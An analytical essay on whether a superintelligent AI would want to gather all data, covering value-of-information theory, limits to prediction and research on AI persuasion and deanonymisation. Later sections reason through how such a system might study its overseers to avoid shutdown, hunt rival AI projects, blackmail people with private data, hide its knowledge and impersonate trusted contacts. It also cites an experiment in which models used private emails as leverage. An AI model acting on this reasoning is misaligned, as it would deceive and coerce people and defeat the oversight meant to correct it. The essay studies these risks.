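The standard example comes from Hirshleifer's *The Private and Social Value of Information* (1971). He imagined people who own claims to corn that pay out only in particular circumstances, such as a wet year. Before anyone knows the weather, they can trade claims to reduce their risk. Announcing the weather before they trade would make some claims worthless and prevent them from sharing the risk. Hirshleifer showed that people who dislike risk would pay an outsider *not* to tell them the weather in advance.

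For example, suppose a wet year and a dry year are equally likely. One farmer will harvest 100 bushels in a wet year and 36 in a dry one, and another the reverse. If they agree to share equally, each is sure of 68. If a forecast reveals the weather before they agree, the lucky farmer has no reason to share, so each now faces an even chance of 100 or 36. If their utility is the square root of their harvest, that gamble is worth as much to them as a certain 64 bushels, so each would trade up to 4 bushels to stop the forecast. Insurance has the same problem, since no company will insure a house that everybody knows is about to burn down.

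Good's proof requires that the agent can still choose, after observing, anything it could have chosen before. The farmers lose the option of sharing because the other party is no longer willing. This problem arises when the information is public. Hirshleifer found that a single person who learned the truth secretly would profit. In his example, someone who owns 80 claims that she alone knows to be worthless sells them at the usual price and buys 133 claims that will pay. The people she trades with bear the loss. A system that serves the city's residents might therefore do better not to publish forecasts of who will fall ill, while one that trades against them would have reason to obtain those forecasts and keep them secret.

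A system can also gain by staying uninformed when it bargains. Suppose the paperclip-making system makes a low final offer for the wire and the seller considers refusing. If the system can find out that he has refused, it will raise its offer rather than lose the shipment. The seller expects this, so he refuses. If the system has made itself unreachable and he knows it, refusing would only lose him the sale, so he accepts. *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) lists the "commitment hazard", where obtaining information makes it harder to commit credibly to an action, among the ways true information can do harm.

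Information can also endanger whoever holds it, which is called the "knowing-too-much hazard". Thieves might threaten a night clerk to get the combination of a safe, but they have no reason to if they know he doesn't have it. Similarly, blackmailers gain nothing from writing to someone known never to open such letters.

The bargaining and threat cases violate a different condition of Good's proof. The averaging in its second step assumes that looking, or being able to look, doesn't change what the agent is trying to find out about. But the seller is more likely to refuse if the system can learn of his refusal, and the thief is more likely to attack if the clerk knows the combination.

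This would probably not restrain a superintelligence much if it dealt only with people, because the harm in both cases depends on others knowing what it knows or can find out. Bostrom notes that the usual value of information rests on idealisations, one of which is that agents are not transparent to one another. Residents who couldn't inspect the system would often be unable to exploit its knowledge. It could learn the combination and pretend that it hadn't. A rival that could read its program would be harder to deceive, and some ignorance might then be valuable. Without such a rival, these cases give the system more reason to hide what it knows than to avoid learning it.

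### What moves the stopping point outwards

A superintelligent AI might collect nearly all the information it could if collecting more took fewer and fewer resources. Bostrom argues that with self-reproducing spacecraft, an agent could acquire much of the reachable universe for roughly the resources needed to build and launch the first one. Acquiring more could then be worthwhile even if each addition brought very little. The same might be true of gathering information if sensors could build more sensors.

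But information differs from matter because another tonne of steel can make as many paperclips as the last one did, while the 28th report on a shipment of wire adds almost nothing. If data is easy to collect, an agent can get close to the most that information can add to one decision, but it can't exceed that limit. To justify collecting everything, a defender of the strong claim must therefore show that the agent faces many decisions, as well as that data is easy to collect.

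With an open-ended goal, there is always another shipment to consider, and what the system learns about one may help with the next. Suppose the system must give up 3,000 boxes to get a machine that tests wire perfectly. Perfect information about a single shipment is worth only 30 boxes, so getting the machine for one shipment would be a large loss. After 100 shipments the system would break even, and every shipment after that would be a net gain.

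The system also has to care about those later shipments. If it gives each one only 90% of the weight of the one before, all the shipments it will ever test count for as much as ten present ones. The machine is then worth 300 boxes, and the system shouldn't buy it. If it gave later shipments enough weight, it should. Discounting the future discourages this purchase because the cost comes first and the benefits come later, but it isn't a general remedy for endless acquisition. Bostrom points out that when an agent will pay for an expansion in the distant future, discounting reduces the present value of both the cost and the benefit.

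A long horizon also makes it harder to know what to ignore. A system that may be working for centuries can't foresee every question it will face, and some events, such as an argument in a kitchen, can only be recorded as they happen. The system therefore has some reason to record things it has no present use for. This reason is strongest where deciding what to keep would take more resources than keeping everything, and weaker for records that somebody else will preserve, because the system can read those later.

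High stakes have the same effect as low prices. If the shipment were a thousand times larger, with every possible gain and loss a thousand times greater, a report costing 5 boxes would be as good a bargain as one costing a two-hundredth of a box is now, and the system should order 27 of them. Moscarini and Smith mention aircraft safety tests and the final trials of new drugs as real cases where another observation costs little compared with what is at stake. If a superintelligence expected one decision to determine the whole future, it might check the relevant facts so thoroughly that it would look obsessive to us.

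Even a modest goal can lead to endless checking. Bostrom describes an agent that wants to make just 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it could check that there are 32 and that they meet the specification, and then check again, because a tiny chance of error always remains. This requires that the agent has no better use for its resources and that further checks have no downside that matters to it. A small preference for leaving other things alone would eventually make it stop, which is one reason to consider deliberately giving systems bounded goals.

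Bostrom's strongest claim is more limited than popular versions of it. He says an agent would place a very high instrumental value on cognitive enhancement "at least in this special case", where its final goals are fairly unbounded and it is in a position to become the first superintelligence, and so perhaps to shape the future as it prefers. Elsewhere he says there is no general reason to expect an agent to seek forms of enhancement that don't help it. It would be strange to claim more for data than he claims for intelligence, since data helps an agent only if the agent can use it.

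His restriction fits the paperclip maker in our city, which has an open-ended goal and no rival of similar ability. It doesn't fit the hospital forecaster, which has only one winter to forecast. For an agent to go on until it had collected nearly everything, most or all of these conditions would have to hold:

1. Its goal is open-ended and it cares about the distant future, so it keeps facing decisions that new facts could improve.
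2. The stakes are very high compared with the cost of collecting, storing and processing another record.
3. It can't cheaply tell in advance which records will matter, so collecting them all costs less than choosing between them.
4. It can act while it collects, or loses little by waiting.
5. Nobody can make it pay for looking, either because they don't notice or because they can't resist.
6. It has no other values, such as respect for people's wishes, that count against the collection.

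## How much could be predicted with all the data?

A new record helps an agent make a decision only if it improves a prediction that matters to that decision. In 1814 the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intellect whose predictions no new record could improve. It knew every force in nature and the position of every object at one instant, and it could analyse all of this information, so it could see the future as clearly as the past.

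Laplace imagined an intellect with exact data and unlimited power to calculate, and nothing it predicts reacts to it. Even with total data access, a superintelligence would have none of these advantages. Its instruments would always be slightly wrong. Because it would be a machine inside the world it was predicting, its computing power would be limited and the things it predicted could react to it. If some events are random, as the standard reading of quantum physics holds, not even Laplace's intellect could foresee them.

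### Chaos

In a chaotic system, tiny differences in the starting state grow exponentially. Suppose the errors in a weather forecast double every two days. An initial error e then grows to e × 2^(t/2) after t days, and the forecast becomes useless when the error reaches some limit L. That happens after

T = 2 × log₂(L/e) days.

Measuring ten times more precisely adds about 6.6 days (2 × log₂(10)) to the forecast, and measuring a million times more precisely adds about 40. Adding a year would require instruments about 10^55 times more precise. The planets' orbits are chaotic too, but errors in them take millions of years to grow large, so astronomers can predict eclipses far ahead.

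The real atmosphere may be even harder to predict than this formula suggests. *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (2025) traces the usual estimate, a limit of about two weeks, to a 1969 paper by the meteorologist Edward Lorenz. Small disturbances can grow faster than large ones, so each improvement in precision may extend the forecast by less than the one before. If successive improvements added 7 days, then 3.5, then 1.75 and so on, the total would never reach 14 days, however precise the measurements became.

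The 2025 paper also challenges the two-week figure. Using past weather, the researchers adjusted the starting conditions in GraphCast, an AI weather model, to reduce its forecast errors. The improved forecasts remained useful for at least 33 days. But this was possible only in hindsight, because the adjustment relied on knowing what weather had followed. The same starting conditions helped a second model less, which suggests that they partly compensated for GraphCast's faults. Researchers also disagree about whether AI weather models reproduce the rapid growth of tiny errors, which *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (2026) examines. A model that damped those errors would make the atmosphere look more predictable than it is.

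Chaos limits detailed forecasts more than forecasts of averages. In July, people in Europe can predict that January will be colder, but not whether it will rain on 14 January.

### Limits on calculation and self-prediction

Even exact data are not enough to predict an outcome if the calculation is too long. Chess players can see every piece, and the game involves no chance, yet nobody knows whether White can always force a win. Chess has more than 10^40 legal positions, far too many to examine one by one.

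Some questions can't be answered with any amount of computing power. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no program can work out, for every possible program, whether it will eventually stop or run forever. A system that had copied all the software in our imaginary city would therefore have no general method for predicting what each program would eventually do. It could run a program and watch, but then it would be observing the result rather than predicting it. This limit matters less in practice, because programmers usually want their software to behave predictably.

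A different limit applies to any device that is part of the universe it predicts. *Physical limits of inference* (Wolpert, 2007) showed that devices that observe, predict or remember share a mathematical structure. Each has a setup that fixes the question, and then gives an answer, which we can treat as yes or no. A device can infer a quantity if, for every yes-or-no question about the quantity's value, some setup guarantees a correct answer. No device can infer every quantity, because none can correctly answer the question "Will your answer to this question be no?"

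For example, suppose engineers ask the city's system whether a lamp will be lit at noon, and wire the lamp to light only if the system answers "no". Answering "no" lights the lamp and answering "yes" leaves it dark, so the system can't give a true answer even if it knows every detail of the wiring. A second system could watch the first and predict the lamp easily, but engineers could build a similar lamp for the second system.

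Wolpert's proof doesn't depend on the laws of physics. His later paper, *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge* (2017), says the limits would remain even if devices could send signals faster than light or compute things that no ordinary computer can. He also defines a much more powerful kind of device, comparable to a universal computer, which can imitate any other computer, and proves that no universe can contain more than one such device.

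Total prediction in the literal sense is therefore impossible, but Wolpert claims to have refuted Laplace only "in a limited sense". A system could still forecast what everyone will buy even if it couldn't predict its own lamp.

### Forecasts that change the outcome

People can behave rather like the lamp. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome. When people use a model, its predictions can therefore change the data that results. The model is performatively stable if no other settings would have predicted that same data better. Its forecasts then fit the data they helped to create, which may differ from the old records.

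Suppose residents like a street market more when they expect a crowd, and the share who attend is 20% plus half the published forecast. If the forecast is 20%, 30% attend, and if it is 60%, 50% attend. Only a forecast of 40% comes true, because 20% plus half of 40% is 40%. A forecaster who didn't know the rule could still find this number by publishing each week's attendance as the next week's forecast. Starting from 0%, the next forecasts would be 20%, 30%, 35%, 37.5% and so on, with the gap to 40% halving each week.

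Repeatedly correcting a forecast doesn't always make it more accurate. If the share of drivers who use a bridge is 0.9 minus 1.5 times the forecast share, the only forecast that comes true is 0.36. A forecaster who starts at 0.4 and uses each result as the next forecast will publish 0.3, then 0.45, then 0.225, each further from 0.36. A system that knew how drivers react to forecasts could calculate 0.36 directly, so one survey of their reactions might be more useful to it than years of traffic records.

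People's reactions to a forecast can make every possible forecast wrong. If every driver avoids the bridge when the forecast is at least 0.5, and every driver uses it otherwise, any published number will be wrong. Other reactions allow more than one forecast to come true. A forecast that a bank will fail may start a run that ruins it, while a forecast that it will survive may keep depositors calm. Either forecast would be right if published, so data on the bank can't determine which one is right. Whoever publishes the forecast then partly chooses the outcome. *Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) calls this steering, as distinct from learning.

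A social forecast can be accurate even if it is performative, meaning that it affects the outcome it predicts. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) describes how to find performative forecasts that no feasible test could distinguish from the truth. A forecast that nobody sees or acts on is not performative, although *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) claims that every forecast about people is. A superintelligence could avoid the problem by keeping its forecasts secret and not acting on them in any way that affected the outcome, but most of them would then be useless to it.

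Opponents have a reason to be unpredictable. Suppose a smuggler chooses between two roads each night, and the police can watch only one. If he takes the coast road 60% of the time and otherwise shows no pattern, the system can learn this from his past trips and predict his choice correctly 60% of the time. If he uses a radioactive source to choose between the roads with equal odds, the system will be right half the time, however much data it has about him. People who try to be random without such help usually fall into patterns, so data on them would still be useful.

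Two capable predictors can also limit how accurately they predict each other. In a simple game, one player wins if both choose the same side of a coin, and the other wins if they choose different sides. If each could always predict the other's choice and respond to it, both would win every round, which is impossible. A superintelligence with a rival of similar ability couldn't overcome this limit by collecting more data.

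### Forecasting lives

We can't learn from these arguments how predictable ordinary people are. In 2017, researchers held a contest called the Fragile Families Challenge to find out. *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, 2020) reports the results of 160 teams. Each team had 12,942 variables on each of 4,242 American families, which interviewers had collected between a child's birth and the age of nine. The teams also had data on six outcomes at age 15 for half the families, and had to predict the same outcomes for the other half. These included the child's school grades, eviction from the family home, and whether the child's main carer had lost a job.

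The organisers scored the predictions with R², which is 0 for predictions no better than guessing the average and 1 for perfect predictions. The best scores were about 0.2 for grades and material hardship, and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. An R² of 0.2 means that the typical error is only about 11% smaller than if the team had always guessed the average. A regression with four variables did almost as well. It used the mother's race, education and marital status at the birth, plus an earlier measure of the outcome or a close substitute. The best predictions from different teams were closer to one another than to the true outcomes.

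A much larger test on the same families suggests that those six outcomes were not unusually hard to predict. Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds of Life Outcomes*, tried to predict 484 outcomes at age 15, training up to 15,160 models for each. The median R² was 0.03, and for 31% of the outcomes the chosen model did no better than predicting the average. The median improvement over a regression with a single variable was 0.01. A few outcomes that tend to change slowly or predictably were much easier, such as the child's height, with an R² of 0.62, and household income, with 0.53. The child's sex and relative height at age nine alone predicted height at 15 almost as well as the best model did.

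Earlier results from Denmark were more encouraging. *Using Sequences of Life-events to Predict Human Lives* (Savcisens, Eliassi-Rad and colleagues, 2023) describes life2vec, a model built from national records of jobs, incomes and hospital visits between 2008 and 2015. The model is a transformer, the type of neural network behind chatbots, trained on each person's life as a text in which every event is a sentence. One task was to predict who would die in the four years from January 2016, using a dataset of 2.3 million residents aged 35 to 55.

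The researchers call the predictions accurate, and life2vec beat the other models they tried by 11%. It scored 0.41 on a scale where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. They examined five deaths among people the model had rated as low-risk, and found that two were from accidents, two from cancer and one from a heart attack. The model also predicted how 9,794 people had answered questions about their personality. It beat an older type of neural network on all four questions tested, but the difference was statistically significant for only two.

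The Danish and American scores measure different things, so comparing them can't show whether government records are better than surveys. Cantrell and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Sivak and others that compared the two directly. A small survey predicted births and adoptions better than much larger government registers did, mainly because it had asked people whether they intended to have children, which the registers did not record.

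Language models have since improved on some older methods. *LifeSentence* (2026) describes a model that reads a person's history up to a random point and predicts the next event. It got both the event and the person's age at the time right in 35.3% of cases, about three times as often as the closest deep-learning alternative. But the next event is easier to predict than how somebody will be doing in six years, especially when it is a routine step such as finishing school. All the models did worse for people in their twenties, when many events happen close together.

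### Simulating people's answers and choices

Researchers have also tried to predict what particular people would say. In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (2024, since revised), Park, Zou and colleagues had an AI interview 1,052 American adults for about two hours each. The participants also completed surveys, played economic games for real money, and answered the same questions again two weeks later. The researchers then gave a language model information about each person and asked it to answer as that person would, without showing it the answers it had to predict.

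| Method | Survey answers correct |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35% |
| The most common answer for everyone | 59.3% |
| Language model with demographic facts | 60.4% |
| Language model with the interview | 69.4% |
| Language model with interview and other survey answers | 72.8% |
| The participants themselves, two weeks later | 79.5% |

The widely quoted figure of 85%, which *Conditional Endorsement* (2026) repeats, comes from the first version of the paper. It is the simulations' accuracy relative to the participants' own consistency, not the share of answers the simulations got right. Giving everyone the most common answer would score 75% by the same measure, based on the revised paper's numbers.

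A better system might predict people's answers more accurately than they could repeat them, so their consistency isn't a strict limit on prediction either. For example, someone who answers "yes" nine times out of ten, at random, will give the same answer on two occasions 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²), but a forecaster who always predicts "yes" will be right 90% of the time.

A fifth of each interview was almost as useful as the whole. When Park and colleagues removed a random 80% of each transcript, the model still got 67.1% of the answers right. About 24 minutes' worth of conversation raised its accuracy by almost 7 points over demographic facts, and the other 96 minutes added only about 2 more. In the economic games, even the interviews and surveys together didn't help. The model's average error was 0.29 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.28 for guessing the average choice, so how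 people describe themselves may not reveal what they will do with money.

Psychologists have had more success predicting choices in laboratory experiments. *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (2025) introduced Centaur, a version of Meta's Llama language model further trained on the results of many psychology experiments. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) accepts that Centaur predicts the decisions of some participants well but questions whether this makes it a theory of the mind. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) similarly objects that Centaur models behaviour without the mental processes that produce it. A superintelligence that wanted only to predict people might not care about that distinction, but understanding the causes of behaviour would help it if circumstances changed so much that old patterns no longer held.

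### Recognising people from text

AI systems are often better at inferring facts already true of a person than at forecasting what will happen to her. For example, a few pages of writing can reveal things the writer never stated. *Large language models predict cognition and education close to or better than genomics or expert assessment* (2025) used essays by people born in Britain in 1958 to predict their cognitive ability and education, though the paper acknowledges that results from that generation may not apply to today's pupils.

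Text can also reveal who wrote it. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) tested an AI agent with web search on 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News who had publicly linked to their LinkedIn pages. After the researchers removed the links and other direct identifiers, the agent correctly identified 226 users and named the wrong person in 25 cases. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4. The researchers also tested the agent on interviews with 33 scientists whose identities the publisher had tried to hide, and judged that it had correctly identified nine.

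Lermen and colleagues warn that people who once linked their accounts publicly are probably easier to find than most. On a harder task, matching Reddit users across different film forums, their method found only 2.8% of the matches when 99% of the matches it reported had to be correct. They also point out that the models use the same clues a skilled investigator would. The main change is that identifying people is now cheap enough to do on a large scale.

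People are easy to identify but hard to predict because each person has a rare combination of traits. Thirty yes-or-no facts have about a billion possible combinations. If yes and no were equally common for each fact, and the facts were unrelated, almost every resident of a city of a million would have a combination that nobody else there had. A system could identify a resident by her combination, but it would have no exact match whose later life could show what usually happens to someone like her.

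### Luck or missing information

Sara McLanahan, an organiser of the Fragile Families Challenge, told Princeton's School of Public and International Affairs (2020) that either luck plays a major role in people's lives or social scientists' theories are missing important variables. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) also calls it plausible that lives are inherently unpredictable over six years. For *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks* (2024), Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues investigated this by interviewing 40 of the families, including many whose children had done much better or worse at school than the best model predicted.

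They divide the average squared error of a forecast into two parts:

E[(Y − f(X))²] = E[Var(Y given X)] + E[(f(X) − E(Y given X))²],

where Y is the outcome, X is everything the forecaster has recorded about a person, and f(X) is the forecast. The first part, irreducible error, exists because people with identical records can have different outcomes. The second, learning error, exists because the forecaster hasn't correctly worked out the average outcome for people with that record. Data on more people reduces the learning error but not the irreducible error. More facts about each person can reduce the irreducible error, but they also create more combinations to learn about.

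This last problem doesn't contradict Good's theorem about free evidence, which applies only to agents that use evidence perfectly, as ordinary statistical methods don't. A superintelligence would probably come closer to using it perfectly, because it could use general knowledge about people where it lacked similar cases.

The name "irreducible error" is also slightly misleading, because the error is irreducible only for a given set of records. A girl called Hennessey answered in the survey that she was "not very close" to her mother, the lowest option. They fought physically, and her mother sometimes threw her out. A better question would have recorded this. Other causes arose after the survey ended. Bella's father died unexpectedly, and her grades fell. Charles was taking his classes online and moved to the basement for one term, where he played video games. His average grade that term was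 1.75, though the model had predicted 3.15. His grades recovered once his mother made him come back upstairs.

No record of Charles at nine could have shown that he would spend one term in the basement six years later. Luck probably explains much of the failure of such long forecasts. But the data were also poor in other ways, as Hennessey's case shows, and the organisers had removed genetic and geographic information to protect the families' privacy. The models may also have been inadequate. Nine years after the Challenge, Cantrell and colleagues got about the same accuracy as its winners, but they deliberately used similar methods and consider it an open question how newer ones would do. These studies therefore don't establish a limit on what a superintelligence could predict.

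If luck is the main reason people's lives are hard to predict, a superintelligence would get most of the achievable accuracy from a few facts about each person and very little from the rest of the data. It would often do better to choose plans that work however a person's life turns out, or to wait and look again later, than to collect more data.

If poor data is the main reason, more of the right information could help considerably. A system may learn more by asking someone whether she wants children than from decades of her tax records. Recent information would be especially useful, because a system that could see Charles in the basement would not need to have predicted his move years earlier and would only have to forecast his grades a few weeks ahead. This supports watching people continuously more than it supports copying every old archive.

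For many purposes, a system wouldn't need to predict individuals. If each of the city's million residents has an independent 1% chance of needing a hospital bed next winter, about 10,000 will need one, and the number will be within 200 of that in roughly 19 winters out of 20. Knowing exactly who will fall ill could only remove this error of about 2%. An epidemic would make the forecast much less certain, because the residents' risks would rise together, but information about the virus would improve the forecast more than another million personal files would.

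## What would a superintelligence want personal data for?

A paperclip maker has an obvious use for facts about the wire it makes into paperclips, but not for facts about the people who live near its factory. Good's theorem doesn't show that it has a use for them, because the theorem is consistent with a resident's diary being no use to the system. To get from wanting information in general to wanting personal data, we also have to assume that people can affect how well the system achieves its goal, and that knowing more about them would change what it does.

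People could matter to the system in our imaginary city in at least five ways. They own things it could use, some of them could stop it, and some could build a rival. It might persuade or pressure them into acting for it, and their wishes might be part of its goal. Each of these would lead it to seek different data about different people.

### Owners, overseers, rivals and beneficiaries

Nearly all the steel in the city belongs to somebody. If the paperclip maker buys from a scrap dealer, it would want to know the lowest price he would accept, and his bank records might help by showing that he has a loan to repay by Friday. His finances matter only because the two are bargaining. If steel trades on an exchange at a posted price, the system needs to know the price and nothing about the seller. A system willing to steal would need to know about guards and locks instead of the dealer's finances,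 but it would still need data only on the people near the steel.

The overseers are the engineers who can switch the system off, the judges who can order them to, and the staff who control its electricity. A system that expected them to interfere would want to know what they monitor, what would alarm them and how fast they could act. This assumes that being stopped would hinder the system's goal and that the system would use what it learned to avoid being stopped. The second assumption can be false even when the first is true. For example, a system that makes forecasts for a hospital can't finish a forecast if someone switches it off, but its designers may have trained it to leave that decision to its operators. It might still study the operators to learn what they want it to report.

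The city's system has no rival of similar ability, but the people who built it could perhaps build another with a different goal. The existing system would have reason to look for such a project if the new system could compete for resources or shut the old one down. A large AI project needs chips and electricity, so shipping records and power bills would probably reveal it with little need for personal data. Personal data would matter most if a small group could build a rival with ordinary equipment, since only the members' messages and movements might then reveal the project.

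The system that must do what each resident wants needs to learn what those wants are, even if nobody owns anything useful to it and nobody can stop it, because otherwise it can't tell whether it is succeeding. This need arises only if the goal refers to individuals rather than to an average, and it justifies collecting records only where asking people wouldn't be enough.

### Pressure

A blackmailer needs data about a particular person. Knowing that a tenth of the city's accountants have stolen from a client doesn't help him unless he knows which ones and has evidence. Similarly, a system that threatens to evict someone must know where she lives, and one that threatens to harm her brother must know who he is. AI models have already used private emails as leverage in an experiment described in a later section.

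Pressuring someone with their personal data is worthwhile only if the system has no scruples that rule it out, the target can do something the system can't do more easily itself, and the threat is more likely to work than to backfire. Someone who is threatened may go to the police, and threatening a thousand people gives each of them a reason to expose the system. Pressure therefore makes a few people's data very valuable, but it is a poor reason to threaten everybody. The system may still have to search widely, since finding one compromised guard among 200 could mean reading all 200 guards' messages.

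### Does personal data make an argument more convincing?

Persuasion is the one use of personal data that researchers have measured extensively, and their results conflict. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) cites evidence that messages matched to someone's personality or values can persuade better than generic ones, but it also cites large studies that found matching messages this way had little benefit over a strong generic prompt.

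Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues report the best-known positive result in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025). They recruited 900 Americans for ten-minute written debates on questions such as whether students should wear school uniforms. Each participant argued an assigned side against another person or against GPT-4, a language model that OpenAI released in 2023. In half of the conditions, the opponent received the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. Participants rated their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5 before and after the debate.

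When GPT-4 had the six facts, the odds that participants ended up agreeing more with their opponent were 81.2% higher (95% confidence interval 26.0% to 160.7%) than in debates between two people without such facts. When GPT-4 and a human opponent differed in persuasiveness, GPT-4 was the more persuasive 64.4% of the time. Without the facts, GPT-4's odds were 21.9% higher than the human baseline, a difference that could easily have been chance. People who received the facts about their opponents did no better than people who didn't.

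The 81.2% figure often quoted as the effect of personal data compares GPT-4 *with* the data to human debaters without it. To isolate the effect of the data, we have to compare GPT-4 with and without the six facts. The two estimates imply that the facts raised the odds by about 49% (1.812 ÷ 1.219). That is a sizeable effect, but it comes from 150 debates of each kind and was only just statistically significant (P = 0.04).

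A far larger study, *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), found a much smaller effect. The researchers had 19 language models talk to 76,977 British adults about 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a position from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation that averaged about nine minutes. The researchers tried three ways of using personal data: giving the model the participant's initial rating and explanation of it, training models on conversations labelled with this information and nine demographic and political facts about the participant, and training a second model to use all of this to pick the most persuasive reply.

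Averaged over the three methods, personal data added 0.43 points to an effect of 8.5 points, with a confidence interval from 0.22 to 0.64. No method in any of the studies added more than one point. Other changes mattered more:

| Change | Points added |
|---|---|
| Giving the model personal data | 0.4 |
| Using ten times as much computing power to train the model | 1.6 |
| Telling the model to rely on facts and evidence | 2.3 |
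| Picking the most persuasive of at least 12 draft replies (open models) | 2.3 |
| Replacing an August 2024 version of GPT-4o with a March 2025 version | 3.5 |

### Why the results differ

Part of the disagreement is probably noise. With only 150 debates of each kind, an estimate can be far too high or too low, and only a large estimate can reach statistical significance. The scales also differ, and a change in odds on a five-point scale doesn't convert directly into points out of 100.

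Personal data may also be less useful when the AI can write longer messages. Salvi and colleagues told GPT-4 to write only one or two sentences at each stage of the debate, so it had to choose what to mention. They found no difference in style between its debates with and without personal data, and suspect that the data helped it choose which issues to raise. In the British experiments, one version of GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation when told to use information. Suppose that only one of ten arguments for a new car park would persuade a certain resident. If a system can make only one argument and has no data on her, it will pick the right one a tenth of the time, so a file that identifies it would be very useful, but a system that can make all ten doesn't need the file.

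A chatbot without a file on its listener still gets information about her from the conversation. If she says she is worried about parking near her mother's flat, it can address that worry. The experiments therefore measured only what data collected in advance adds to the information from the conversation, which is less than the total value of knowing about a person.

Even perfect knowledge of people helps a system persuade them only if different messages work best on different people. Suppose argument A moves tenants by 10 points and homeowners by 8, argument B moves tenants by 8 and homeowners by 10, and the city has equally many of each. Using either argument on everyone moves people by 9 points on average, while giving each group the argument that works better on it moves them by 10. Now suppose A moves tenants by 12 and homeowners by 9, while B moves both by 8. A is then the better argument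 for everyone, so knowing who rents doesn't help. Hackenburg and colleagues take the small effect they found as evidence that people differ little in how they respond to the same messages.

Wrong data can be worse than none. In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026), personalised appeals for donations raised more than generic ones in one of two studies, but appeals personalised for the wrong kind of recipient did worse than generic ones in both. A system that could measure how unreliable its records were could avoid this loss by using the generic appeal instead.

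None of these experiments tested a system that had ten years of someone's messages, or one able to find an argument that would persuade only that person. They are good evidence about what models from 2023 to 2025 could do with a few personal facts, but weaker evidence about what a superintelligence could do with a complete archive. Even a small effect might be worthwhile for a system that could read each person's file with very little computation. If tailoring changed the votes of 0.4% of a million residents, it would change 4,000 votes.

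### Persuading without a file

By 2026, AI had become better than expert humans at persuading people in text conversations. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) had found no reliable average difference between AI and people across earlier studies. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, a preprint by Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues first posted in June 2026, then reported four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the issues and had about eight hours of paid preparation. They shifted opinions by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, and the AI models shifted them by 4.6 points more.

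The researchers instructed the models to supply information about the issue, and they attribute the AI's advantage to how much it supplied. The AI wrote 294 words per message, almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 in about a minute and a half. When the researchers slowed the AI down and shortened its messages to match, it no longer had an advantage over debaters who had since practised against it. A persuader that wins by volume needs to know fairly little about the listener. It may not even need to know the subject well, since inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones.

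In the last of the four experiments, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a conversation about something else, a conversation with the AI raised the average gift by 21.3 pence and one with a professional fundraiser raised it by 6.6 pence. However, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 among people the researchers surveyed again five to ten months after the first three experiments. A system that wanted lasting support would therefore have to keep talking to people.

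Personal data may be more useful for deciding whom to talk to. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt et al., 2026) reports on AI conversations that promoted real petitions to 14,779 British adults. In the second study, the conversations raised the share who signed by 19.7 percentage points. They mainly changed the opinions of people who hadn't supported the cause and the behaviour of people who already had. This finding comes from an exploratory analysis and needs confirming. If it holds, a system that wanted signatures should look for existing supporters, and one that wanted converts should look for people who don't yet support the cause. Either system would need to know only whether each person already supports it.

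Getting people to listen is the harder problem. In *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (2026), Karthik Tadepalli argues that laboratory results haven't carried over to real politics because participants in experiments agree in advance to pay attention. One campaign in the 2026 US midterm elections reported that only 1.7% of the voters it targeted replied to its chatbot. Tadepalli also notes that Republicans, who paid for about 90% of the AI-generated advertising, did worse in the election than in the polls, though this is weaker evidence because many other things affect an election. The low response rate suggests another use for personal data. A woman is much more likely to reply to a message that appears to come from her sister, at a time when she usually answers, than to one from a stranger. A system that could impersonate people convincingly might therefore gain more from data about whom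 its targets trust than from data about which arguments they like.

### Would aggregate data be enough?

For many of these purposes, the system could do without individual records. *How generative artificial intelligence is upending theories of political persuasion* (Petrova, 2026) reports that a study in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* found highly customised messages worked no better than a single basic argument. To choose that argument, the system could test several on a random sample. With a sample of 1,000 residents, it could estimate the share who agree with something to within about 3 percentage points, 19 times out of 20, and the margin is almost the same for a city of 100,000 as for a city of 10 million. Data on all the remaining residents would remove this error, but would seldom change which argument the system used.

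This objection holds for mass persuasion, setting prices and planning hospital beds, but it fails where the system has to act differently towards particular people. A survey can estimate how many engineers have doubts about the system, but it can't identify the one who is about to switch it off. The system also can't learn from an average what a particular resident wants for her father's funeral. The objection therefore removes much of the reason to collect everyone's data for prediction and persuasion, but leaves most of the reason to collect it for finding, pressuring or serving individuals.

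### Would a few officials matter more than everyone else?

Some people would have far more influence over the system than others. If a dozen people could order its shutdown, it would have reason to study them before studying a million residents.

But a system that can read more than a dozen files may have reason to do so. Suppose the paperclip maker expects to gain 10,000 boxes of paperclips from each of the 12 officials' files and an average of a hundredth of a box from each of the million others. The officials' files are then worth 120,000 boxes, and the others 10,000 in total. If reading a file uses up a thousandth of a box, reading the million others would use up 1,000 boxes, so the system should read them too. If reading a file uses up a fiftieth of a box, reading the others would use up 20,000, so the system should read only the officials' files unless it can tell which of the others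 are worth reading.

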